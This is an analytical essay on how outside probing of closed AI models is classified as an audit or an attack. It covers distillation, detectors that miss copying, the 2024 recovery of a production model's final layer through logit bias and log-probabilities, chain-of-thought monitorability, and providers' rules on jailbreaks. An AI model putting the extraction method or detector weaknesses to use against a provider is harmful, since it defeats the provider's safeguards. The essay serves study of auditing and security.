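# When outside probing of an AI model's behavior counts as an audit and when as an attack

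## Audits, attacks and the people who probe AI models from outside

Anyone with an account can study a commercial AI model by sending it questions and reading the answers. Universities, government institutes, nonprofits and rival companies all do this, some to check a company's safety claims and some to copy its product. The model's provider, the company that owns it and controls access to it, has rules about which of these uses it allows, but it can rarely tell from a question why someone is asking. Suppose two customers each map what a closed model refuses to answer by sending it the same 10,000 questions. A closed model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, are not published. The provider receives identical traffic from both customers, even if one publishes a report on the gaps in the model's safeguards and the other trains a competing model on the answers.

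Monitors designed to catch model copying can also flag honest testing. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, built a monitor that looks for groups of accounts jointly copying a model, and tried it on public logs of real chat traffic. Simulated groups of honest testers, running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, set off the monitor in 79–80% of weeks, as often as copying did. In Khilar's words, "a customer benchmarking a model from ten accounts looks like a distiller." Detectors can also miss copying. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), two detectors recognized the traffic of one copying method but could barely distinguish another, which sends a fixed list of questions, from ordinary use.

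Besides the questions themselves, providers have network addresses, payment details and request metadata. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes using such data to trace copying campaigns to particular companies. The customer's identity is good evidence of purpose when the customer is a rival laboratory, but much weaker evidence when the customer is a graduate student.

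### What an outsider can see

An outsider can probe a model by typing messages one at a time into a chat window, or through a programming interface (API), which lets a script send thousands of messages, adjust settings and store every reply. Either way, the outsider sees only the model's outputs, such as answers, refusals and error messages, and how these change over months. Researchers call this black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with white-box access to the weights and internal computations, and with "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds a gray-box level, where the tester gets some internal signals but not the weights. Most third-party evaluations today have only black-box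 access.

How much an audit can establish through black-box access depends on the claim being tested. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum an audit needs, and credits it with letting the auditor choose the inputs and try situations that have not yet come up in use. Bucknall, Chan and colleagues conclude that the other kinds of access allow substantially more scrutiny. Both seem right, because outputs can prove that a failure exists but are poor evidence that none does.

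The most contested hidden item is the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. OpenAI withheld it when it released its o1 models in September 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison interpreted one of the company's reasons as wanting to stop others from training on the reasoning, and objected that developers were losing the ability to see how a model had handled their prompts. Withholding it is now routine. According to OpenAI's current documentation, developers pay for reasoning tokens (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write) but cannot see them through the API. Anthropic provides at most a summary written by a different model, according to *Thinking*, the equivalent page for its Claude models. By default, many newer Claude models return an empty field and an encrypted copy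 of the reasoning. A customer who asks the model to put its internal reasoning into the answer may get a refusal labeled "reasoning_extraction". Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, warns that trying to get the raw reasoning by other methods may breach its use policy and lead to throttling or suspension.

### What providers protect and why outsiders check

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) lists what could be stolen from an AI developer. Toner heads a security research center at Georgetown University and formerly sat on OpenAI's board. The list starts with the model's weights, a file of probably several terabytes, followed by algorithmic secrets, which can be as short as a sentence, and then training datasets and chip designs. Copying a model's answers mainly threatens the training data, because a rival can use a strong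 model to generate material it would otherwise have to collect or write.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also argues that copying is a safety risk, because copied models are unlikely to keep safeguards such as those against helping with bioweapons. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying this, but the argument seems plausible, since there is no reason to expect a model trained on another's capable answers to pick up its refusals unless the trainer copies those too.

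The other side raises the old objection to companies evaluating their own products. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which a developer racing its competitors also decides when its own system is too risky to release. They also cite pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) makes the narrower complaint that developers advertise the results of internal testing but do not release reproducible evaluations, so outsiders cannot validate those results.

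Few people dispute the value of outside assessment in principle. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, accepts in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and add independence of method, though only "in appropriate contexts". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, goes further and calls third-party evaluators "crucial" in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). People disagree about who counts as an evaluator and which prompts an evaluator may enter.

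### Audit, red teaming, distillation, extraction

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, which gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organization meets a standard. They reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work with deep access to non-public information, and consider tests of public products valuable but insufficient. By that definition, almost nobody outside a company audits its models without its cooperation. A looser definition is more useful for outside probing, in which an audit is probing meant to establish and report whether a model matches a claim or meets a standard.

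Behavioral characterization is more neutral. It systematically describes what a model does across many inputs, such as how often it refuses, where it errs and what biases it shows. The 10,000 answers in the opening example are data for such a description, before either customer has decided what to do with them. Red teaming means trying to make a model fail or misbehave so that someone can fix the flaws this exposes. Much of it is writing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

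Distillation is training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Toner says there is nothing inherently wrong with it. Google distills its cheaper Gemini Flash models from its larger ones. Academics distill commercial models for research, and the field largely accepts this as long as they are not building a commercial competitor. Objections to distillation therefore depend on who owns the teacher and what the student is for.

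Model extraction is an older and less precise term. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) begins its short history of the subject in 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues showed that a moderate number of queries could reproduce simple models such as decision trees and shallow neural networks. In 2020 Jagielski and colleagues distinguished accuracy extraction from fidelity extraction. Diao and colleagues explain that a copy with accuracy matches the original on natural inputs, while a copy with fidelity matches it even on adversarial inputs, which are chosen to make the model fail. By 2024 researchers had recovered part of the weights of language models in commercial use.

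"Extraction" therefore covers everything from imitating a model's answers to recovering its parameters. Toner's testimony that distillation cannot steal an entire model does not conflict with the 2024 result, which recovered only part of a model and relied on specially designed queries. Readers who see that a company suffered "model extraction" still need to find out which kind.

### Three groups and what each one needs

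Independent evaluators need many queries to measure a model's behavior. A model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so evaluators can't reliably estimate how often it refuses from a single response. By the ordinary formula for sampling error, estimating a refusal rate near 50% to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 independent queries. Comparing ten languages at that precision takes ten times as many, so evaluators automate the queries. The international network's guidance, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), describes automated evaluation as testing with repeatable methods that score individual items, often using another language model as the scorer. In a provider's logs, this testing appears as a script sending thousands of similar prompts on a narrow topic.

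Interpretability researchers ordinarily examine a model's weights to learn why it behaves as it does. From outside they need substitutes, and one of the best is token probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If one model begins a refusal with probability 0.51 and another with probability 0.999, both print the same refusal when randomness is turned off, but the first is close to complying. Researchers can see this difference in the probabilities, but without them they would need many repeated trials. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error a developer could get when requesting these probabilities from GPT-5 series models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

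The same researchers want the raw chain of thought. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) explain that third parties cannot reproduce developers' published scores from a summary. These scores measure how readable a model's reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects the real computation, and how well a monitor can catch misbehavior by reading it. Developers compute all of them on the raw text. For instance, one test for hidden messages rewords the reasoning and checks whether the model's performance drops. A tester who receives only a different model's paraphrase lacks the original text needed to run this test.

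Outside access to models' reasoning has become a more pressing issue. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models, and outsiders mostly have to take such reports, good or bad, on trust. Davies and Bearman accept that providers have legitimate reasons to withhold reasoning traces, because rivals could train on them and they sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer omits. They would give access only to qualified third parties. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has already received raw chains of thought from several developers under agreed terms.

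Another substitute is a replica, a small open model that the researcher trains on the closed model's answers and whose internals the researcher then examines. Diao and colleagues trace a version of this to 2017, when Papernot and colleagues trained a stand-in for an image classifier and used it to craft inputs that would fool the original. A replica is useful for this purpose only to the extent that it reproduces the original's mistakes. The researcher therefore wants fidelity, while a commercial copier may be content with accuracy, but training the replica is still distillation by any definition.

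Red-teamers need prompts that look like misuse because they are testing for misuse. To learn whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent, a tester has to ask for that help in as many disguised forms as a determined criminal would try. Even a few such queries can cause the tester trouble, because their content is what a safeguard classifier (a program that screens queries, answers or accounts for forbidden use) is built to catch.

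### Probing a model, and using a model to probe something else

"Security research" on AI can mean two activities that people often confuse. One is testing the model itself, and the other is using the model as a tool to test something else, such as somebody's web server or phone. A request to write working attack code for a known software flaw could be part of either. A red-teamer sends it to see whether the model refuses. A penetration tester, hired by a company to break into its systems, sends it to find out for the client whether the attack works.

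A penetration tester mainly needs the agreement of the server's owner, whereas a red-teamer targets no server and only the provider has a grievance. Public disputes tend to blur this difference, partly because providers use the same systems to police both activities. Toner describes distillation as one of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, and warns that measures against any of them are likely to flag legitimate customers. Anthropic's response to distillation included stricter verification for security research programs, because distillers had set up fraudulent accounts through them. A penetration tester with no interest in how Claude works may therefore face extra checks because of a dispute about copying it. Conversely, a provider that gives penetration testers generous access has not agreed to let anyone study its model.

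### Where the line gets drawn

Three mechanisms sort permitted probing from forbidden probing, and each would handle the opening example differently.

Under a provider's terms of service, whether probing is a breach can depend on its purpose. According to Toner, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all judged the campaigns they detected to be breaches because the aim was to train competing models. By that test, probing a model to copy it is a breach, but probing it for a safety report is not. But Stanford HAI found that leading companies' policies did not let researchers jailbreak their systems even to assess threats to national security. Such restrictions led to a 2024 proposal for "safe harbors", promises not to ban or sue researchers who act in good faith.

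Automated enforcement relies on patterns of use. Anthropic says a typical distillation prompt may look harmless on its own, and lists the signs of distillation as massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that is valuable for training. An evaluator's script shares at least the volume and the repetition. If the evaluator's and the distiller's accounts look alike in other respects, an automated system will flag both or neither.

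Public law includes statutes on hacking, copyright and trade secrets and, since 2026, federal policy aimed at distillation. A court can hear evidence about purpose and method that no classifier has. How the older statutes apply is unsettled. Toner says only that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data "could potentially" count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means.

A lawful query can breach the provider's contract, and a query that the contract allows can trigger the provider's classifier. The order in which these checks apply matters a good deal to the researcher, because the classifier comes first and has the least information about why anyone is asking. The provider's staff may look at the account later, if the researcher appeals or someone notices, and most cases will never reach a judge.

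## The queries that evaluation and copying have in common

Rare failures take even more queries to measure than common refusals do. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in a fraction p of its replies to a certain kind of question. A tester who sends n independent questions and counts the bad replies can estimate p with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of √(p(1−p)/n). If the true rate is 1%, reducing the standard error to 0.1 percentage points takes 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² = 9,900 queries. Measuring ten such behaviors this precisely takes 99,000 queries, about as many as the 100,000-odd prompts in a copying campaign that Google reported in 2026.

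That is still a fairly loose measurement. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a tester who wants to be within 0.1 points needs about 38,000 queries per behavior. If a model passes n trials without a failure, the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n, so claiming a rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. These figures assume independent questions. Ten thousand prompts built from fifty templates give less information than 10,000 independent ones, because a model tends to pass or fail the variants of a template together.

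Copying can take fewer queries than this. Khilar trained a very small model on question-and-answer pairs of the kind a copier would collect. Its score on a school mathematics test started at 3.5% and rose by 10.4 points with 3,000 pairs and by 15.9 points with 10,000. The answers came from existing datasets, not from a live commercial model, and real campaigns can be far larger (Anthropic has reported one of more than 151 million exchanges). A provider can reasonably treat millions of queries as a warning sign. But in the range of a few thousand to a hundred thousand queries, a careful safety test may well send more than a copier does.

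### From answers to a student model

In distillation, the copier chooses prompts, sends them to the teacher, stores the replies, and trains the student to reproduce them. In the simplest form of training, the student assigns a probability to each token of the teacher's reply, given the prompt and the reply's earlier tokens. A training program adjusts the student's weights to raise these probabilities across the whole collection. With prompts qᵢ and replies rᵢ, it minimizes −Σ log P(rᵢ | qᵢ), where P is the student's probability. If training goes well, the student also gives teacher-like answers to prompts outside the collection.

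The simplest attacker in *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defenses, asks each question once, keeps the reply word for word and trains on the replies without filtering them. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* compares six methods that are more elaborate, including one that generates follow-up questions and one that trains the student model to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. With 1,000 queries each, the complicated training methods did not consistently beat plain imitation.

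The same benchmark shows how closely a copier's prompts can resemble an evaluator's. Its shared pool of questions comes from twelve public collections. One is a log of real chats, but most of the others are standard tests, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). An evaluator who runs MMLU and a copier who draws on it can send the same text in the same order.

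Like a copier, an auditor chooses prompts and stores the replies, but the auditor then compares the replies with an answer key or scoring guide and reports how often the model failed. Before that comparison, the auditor and the copier hold the same file. *DistillGuard* explicitly assumes that a provider can shorten or alter a reply before sending it but cannot inspect what the customer does with it afterwards. Under this assumption, the provider cannot see the step that separates an audit from distillation, because it takes place on the customer's own computers.

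Some detectors have nevertheless performed very well in tests. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) compared batches of 1,500 queries with a provider's past traffic. Their detector flagged every batch that consisted purely of copying queries and only 0.3% of harmless batches. But the harmless batches contained chat messages and ordinary task inputs such as film reviews. The detector measures whether a batch differs from the usual traffic, and a safety tester's batch of disguised weapons questions differs from it too.

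Khilar ran the same statistical test on real weekly chat logs, and the test raised false alarms 11.6% of the time at a threshold meant to allow 1%. Khilar's own monitor caught coordinated accounts more often when they asked human-written mathematics questions than when they asked machine-generated ones, although machine-generated questions are the more typical distillation material. Khilar concluded that the monitor was detecting a coordinated shift of topic rather than copying.

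### Eliciting, critiquing and grading

The content of a query might still reveal that its sender is copying the model, even when the number of queries does not. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a list of the techniques that copiers use, focusing mostly on the chain of thought. The Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) concedes that people can use every technique on the list for harmless reasons, and calls detection "a significant technical challenge" as a result.

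| Technique in the brief | What a copier gets from it | Ordinary research use |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Worked solutions to train on | Checking whether the reasoning supports the answer |
| Submitting a chain of thought for critique | Corrections, and clues to how the model organizes a solution | Testing whether the model notices planted errors |
| Asking the model to grade answers and explain its grades | Its criteria and judgments | Scoring thousands of replies and checking the scorer |
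| Training a classifier to tell teacher from student | Feedback that pulls the student toward the teacher | Identifying which model an interface is serving |
| Generating sets of prompts and answers | Training data | Building or validating a test |

Automated grading is the technique evaluators need most, because reading 99,000 replies by hand is impractical. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited companies that resell access to commercial models. To compare how the resold and official versions responded to jailbreaks, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rate the harmfulness of each reply using a published scoring guide. If a tester buys the tested model and the grader from the same provider, that provider receives twice as many queries, and half of them contain harmful text for the grader to assess.

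Conscientious evaluators ask a grader for the full reasoning behind its score, the same request that, according to the Forum, distinguishes a copier from an ordinary user. A bare score of 4 out of 5 doesn't show whether the grader applied the guide or just rewarded long answers, and the explanation is the quickest way to find out.

The case against a customer is stronger when they use tricks to obtain reasoning that the provider has deliberately hidden, because they then know that the provider objects. But auditors and copiers want the same text, since the tests of readability and faithfulness that Davies and Bearman describe also need the raw reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) treats this as a trade-off built into the product, in which richer outputs make a system more transparent but also easier to distill. It adds that student models still recover a fair amount of ability from summarized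 output, so summaries do not fully protect the provider.

The Forum's two categories also leave out an academic who distills a closed model without permission in order to study it. The Forum describes authorized distillation as taking place within a company or drawing on an openly licensed model, and adversarial distillation as the work of "malicious actors".

### Part of a commercial model, recovered in 2024

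Copying a model's answers does not give the copier its weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that queries could also recover a small part of the weights themselves.

The method depends on the last step a language model takes before choosing a token. By then the model has condensed the prompt into a hidden state, a list of d numbers. It multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to get the logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and d is usually several thousand, so the model computes the logits from a much shorter list of numbers.

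A toy model with four tokens and d = 2 shows why this matters. Let the hidden state be (a, b), and let the last layer compute the logits (a, b, a + b, a − b). Three prompts might produce:

- hidden state (1, 0), logits (1, 0, 1, 1)
- hidden state (0, 1), logits (0, 1, 1, −1)
- hidden state (2, 3), logits (2, 3, 5, −1)

An outsider who sees only the logits can still work out that the third list equals twice the first plus three times the second. Every further prompt will also give some mixture of the first two. The rank of the stacked table is the largest number of lists of which none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is 2, so the outsider has learned d without seeing a hidden state.

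Rounding errors in real outputs make every list look slightly new, so the team calculated how much each additional direction contributed and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose d is 2,048, they measured 2,047. On GPT-2 Small, another open model, they measured 757 instead of the published 768, and found that the model effectively used only that many dimensions.

The team knew of no commercial provider that returned whole lists of logits. OpenAI's API did return the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and its logit bias setting let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Using the two together, the team could reconstruct the rest of the list. The same calculation then gave them the final layer, up to an unknown linear transformation.

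For OpenAI's ada and babbage models, recovering that layer cost $4 and $12. Finding the hidden dimension of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. The team estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000 but did not attempt it. They did not expect to reach a second layer this way, because the method fails at the nonlinear steps between layers.

This traffic should have been easy to recognize because it consisted of random prompts with systematically varied bias settings, and extracting the layer of ada alone took up to 20 million queries. But OpenAI could not have determined from the method alone whether it was under attack. It had approved the extraction in advance. It later confirmed the results and asked the team not to publish the size of the GPT-3.5 models. The team agreed and deleted the data.

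According to the web page for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers built a working version of the attack in November 2023 and notified the affected services in December. Google changed its interface after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both restricted queries that combine log-probabilities with logit bias, which makes the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias and was not vulnerable.

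### Checking what an interface serves

One of the cheapest audits also uses log-probabilities. Customers who pay for a named model usually have no way to confirm that they are getting it, or that it is the same model as last month. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) every hour for more than four months. Each query consisted of the single letter "x" and requested one token with its log-probabilities.

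Tokens' log-probabilities vary a little from one query to the next even when the model stays the same, so a single difference doesn't show that the model has changed. The basic method is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. It takes a batch of earlier replies and a batch of later ones, averages each token's log-probability within each batch, and measures the gap between the averages. It then shuffles the replies between the batches many times. If random shuffles hardly ever produce a gap that large, the model or the system that runs it has probably changed.

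On test models, this method detected a single step of further training. In live monitoring, the researchers compared each day's replies with the next day's and set a high threshold for flagging a change. They collected over 1.7 million responses and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, but could not verify them. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius volunteered that it regularly makes changes. xAI and Fireworks did not answer.

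Hourly monitoring of one endpoint costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but the provider has to return log-probabilities and allow one-token outputs. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI made one-token queries to its GPT-4.1 models impossible on OpenRouter, though not on its own API, by requiring at least 16 tokens of output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), doesn't need log-probabilities. Its method looks for prompts on which two or more tokens tie for most likely, so that a tiny change in the model shows up in the output text.

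Other audits compare whole replies with a trusted reference. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from the original model and from the endpoint being tested. They counted how often two replies had the same token in the same position, and flagged the endpoint if replies from the same source matched better than replies from different sources. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's open Llama models failed this test, which cost under $1 per audit.

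An honest company can fail the test. Companies run the same model with different software, default instructions and randomness settings, and each of these changes the text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For? (2025)* reports that software differences alone can produce false results, and that the test usually missed smaller models whose operator had stored the weights at lower precision to save money.

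In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies recalibrated the Gao test to tolerate legitimate settings and allowed it 200 requests. It never detected an endpoint that diverted 10% of requests to a cheaper model. Their own method first adjusts for whatever shifts all the replies together, then counts individual replies that remain very improbable under the advertised model. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 honest endpoints. In one set-up, it never detected the substitute, which was the previous release of the same model.

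*API-TAIL* requires the weights of the advertised model, so outsiders cannot use it on GPT or Claude. For closed models, the only available reference is the provider's official interface, which Zhang and colleagues used to audit resellers. They compared fingerprints, meaning a model's characteristic replies to a fixed set of questions, and found that 11 of the 24 endpoints they tested at three services did not match the advertised model. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official interface and about 37% through the resellers.

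When the researchers tested the fingerprinting method on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones and passed 5% of the substitutes. Those error rates are too low to explain 11 failures in 24, but a match with another model does not prove that the reseller was serving it.

Many of these audits send too few queries to resemble copying by volume, but an auditor, like a copier, may want to go unnoticed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that a provider could recognize monitoring queries and give consistent answers only to those. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore aims for test prompts that blend into ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their audit, because a warning might have changed what the resellers served.

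### How security catalogues classify probing

Security specialists have standard names for much of this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It classes model extraction as a privacy attack, alongside attempts to recover training data. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems, lists model extraction as a form of exfiltration through an inference API. It has separate entries for jailbreaks and for building a stand-in model. It also lists ordinary API access, because attackers need it too.

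Both catalogues assume an attacker. They are useful for naming a method, and a provider that matches a customer's traffic to an ATLAS entry learns something about what the customer is doing. But jailbreaks match an entry whether a red-teamer or a criminal writes them, and an interpretability researcher's replica of a model matches one too. Carlini and colleagues had the owner's consent when they carried out what NIST defines as model extraction.

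### Where the differences lie

The clearest difference between copying and evaluation is whether anyone trains a model, called a student, on the replies, and the evidence of that training is in the student. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes that providers plant a faint statistical pattern in their outputs and later look for it in suspect models. In principle this would not implicate evaluators, because they don't train a model on the replies. The method doesn't yet work reliably. When *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* tested it and two similar methods on students trained on 1,000 replies, the patterns often failed to carry over. A method that compares a suspect model's behavior with the original model's also could not consistently tell students from unrelated models.

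Even if detection were perfect, people would disagree about what counts as training on the outputs. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, gives an example in *The distillation panic*, a 2026 post in his newsletter Interconnects. A lab uses a GPT model to produce data for a small tool that converts PDFs to text, uses the tool to produce a much larger dataset, and trains a new model from scratch on that dataset. He asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT, and there is no obvious answer.

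Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because he considers distillation standard practice. He would rather focus on how the accused Chinese laboratories gained access, since he thinks they stand apart for jailbreaking, hacking and faking identities. A concealed identity does seem a better sign of bad faith than any pattern of prompts. Auditors who conceal things mostly conceal which queries are tests, which they can do from an account in their own name, and they tend to identify themselves when they publish. A false name is not conclusive, because an auditor has good reason to use one during the test if the provider might tamper with the results, but it is hard to think of an innocent need for thousands of them.

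Auditors and copiers also differ somewhat in what they keep and publish. An auditor can often discard the full replies and work with scores, but a copier may not need the full replies either. One of the six methods in the benchmark kept only the short answers it extracted from each reply, and its student averaged 61.05% across six tests, within a tenth of a point of the best. The student's style was the least like the teacher's, but its abilities were not noticeably worse. A file of multiple-choice answers can therefore still be used as training data.

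Deleting the replies, as Carlini and colleagues did with their extracted data, reassures the provider but leaves other researchers with less to check. Gao and colleagues instead released a million replies from five models so that others could develop better tests. Releasing a closed model's replies in the same way would let anyone verify the audit, but it would also complete the first two steps of distillation for every reader.

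## What providers' terms of service forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, forbid customers from using its models or their outputs to produce training material for models meant to replace its own. The ban includes outputs gathered for an evaluation if someone later uses or supplies them for such training, so it affects auditors who share a closed model's replies. An auditor who sends replies to a rival laboratory for its next training run clearly breaks the rule. If the auditor posts them on a public website and the laboratory downloads them, whether the auditor has broken the rule depends on what "supplied" means, which OpenAI does not define.

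Customers accept both a contract and a usage policy, and which contract they accept depends on how they reach the model.

| Provider | Contract for chat users | Contract for API customers | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Terms of Use, January 1, 2026 | Services Agreement, January 1, 2026 | Usage policies, November 20, 2026 |
| Anthropic | Consumer Terms, October 8, 2025 | Commercial Terms, June 17, 2025 | Usage Policy, November 12, 2026 |
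| Google | Terms of Service | Gemini API Additional Terms | Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, December 17, 2024 |

Three of these dates come from ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. The Services Agreement date is from its *OpenAI Business Terms* record, and the other two are from its records of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* and *Usage Policy*.

### Scripts and accounts

The same script can be allowed or forbidden depending on where it sends its questions. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid chat users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid access by bot or script unless the customer has an API key or other permission. API customers may send automated queries, so these bans mainly affect people who want to audit the chat app itself. The app can answer differently from the API because the provider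 adds its own instructions and features. Without permission to use a script, auditors of the app would have to type in every question by hand to comply with the terms, even in an audit of 9,600 questions.

Both companies also require accurate registration details, so an auditor who registers under a false name to keep the provider from recognizing the test breaches the terms before testing begins.

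The rules on extra accounts are less clear-cut. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using them to avoid detection, get around guardrails, or send similar prompts that would violate the policy anyway. A tester who openly compares a free account with a paid one does not fit that description. But a researcher whom Anthropic has banned is not allowed to return through another account, and a colleague who lends the researcher a login also breaks the policy. OpenAI forbids spreading queries over several accounts to get around a rate limit, whatever the queries contain.

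### Working out how the model is built

All three companies forbid reverse engineering, which means studying a finished product to work out how it was built. OpenAI forbids attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, including models and algorithms. The May 2025 version of its Services Agreement counted "model extraction or stealing attacks" as reverse engineering, without defining either term. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers to "reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component of the Services", and give parameter weights as an example.

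Carlini and colleagues' recovery of a model's last layer would plainly have breached these clauses without OpenAI's approval. The wording applies less clearly to studies that describe a model's behavior. A study that finds a model refuses more often in Welsh than in English has not discovered any component, but one that infers from the replies that the provider quietly sends hard questions to a larger model arguably has. A customer might badly want to know about that practice.

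OpenAI's November policy adds a rule that customers must not try to extract hidden chains of thought, which it calls "protected reasoning," through unauthorized access, reverse engineering or circumvention of safeguards. The rule seems to allow asking a model to explain its answer, but probably not rephrasing a request for its raw reasoning after it refuses, even for a researcher who wants to test whether the published summary is faithful.

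### Training another model on the answers

The companies' rules on training differ a good deal. Anthropic's usage policy is the strictest because it forbids customers to use outputs "to train an AI model" without prior authorization, whether or not the new model competes with Claude. Anthropic's Commercial Terms are narrower. The clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products* forbids training "competing AI models" without Anthropic's approval, and ConductAtlas points out that the agreement never defines a competing product. API customers have to follow both documents, so the stricter rule applies.

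Google's API terms forbid developing models that compete with its services. According to ConductAtlas, Google's general Terms of Service more broadly ban using AI output to train models. ConductAtlas advises companies to check whether the terms for a particular service change that rule.

OpenAI's ban applies only to models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own, but it covers many kinds of help with training them. Customers may not use a GPT model to write training tasks or scoring guides for such a model, rank its answers, or filter its training data. These restrictions apply "even if you do not train the resulting model". The policy allows research, evaluation and benchmarking within these limits.

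Suppose a university uses a GPT model to grade the replies of a startup's chatbot. The university is allowed to put the grades in a report. But if it does the grading for the startup, and the startup uses the grades to choose its chatbot's training data, the university has helped to train a substitute for the GPT model.

The 2025 Services Agreement contains a "Permitted Exception", and the November policy still refers to one. The exception let customers train models that mainly classify or organize data, provided they did not distribute or sell those models to others. It also let them customize OpenAI's models through its fine-tuning service. An evaluator could therefore train a classifier on GPT's harmfulness ratings and use it in-house, but the exception would not cover publishing the classifier so that others could check the evaluation. Training a classifier on Claude's ratings would require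 Anthropic's authorization even for in-house use.

### Jailbreaks and "unsolicited safety testing"

Red-teamers face the most explicit prohibitions. OpenAI bans circumventing its safeguards. Anthropic forbids bypassing guardrails without prior authorization, for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the model reads). Google treats attempts to get around its safety protections as a sign of misuse.

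OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing", in the same list as weapons development and real-money gambling, but doesn't define the phrase. It presumably covers more than attempts to break the safeguards, because the next item on the list already forbids those. Testing how often a model refuses dangerous questions is safety testing in the ordinary sense, but it is also "model evaluation", which the same policy permits. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) does not include the ban in its list of changes.

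Each company allows for exceptions. OpenAI may grant them to "specific partners" case by case, after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Google "may make exceptions" to its prohibited-use policy for educational, scientific or other reasons, but it alone decides when.

Anthropic has sometimes invited jailbreaks. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many topics, against an unreleased version of its safeguards. But its bug bounty for ordinary security flaws excludes jailbreaks, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes red-teaming of its models. On the bounty's page, Anthropic asks people who "encounter" jailbreaks to report them by email. It is unclear whether this request authorizes anyone to look for them, and a careful university lawyer would probably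 assume that it doesn't.

Stanford HAI found that well-intentioned researchers had to either wait for "unresponsive" access programs or risk losing their accounts. Its comparison also covered Meta's Llama 2 and the image generator Midjourney.

### Publishing what the tests found

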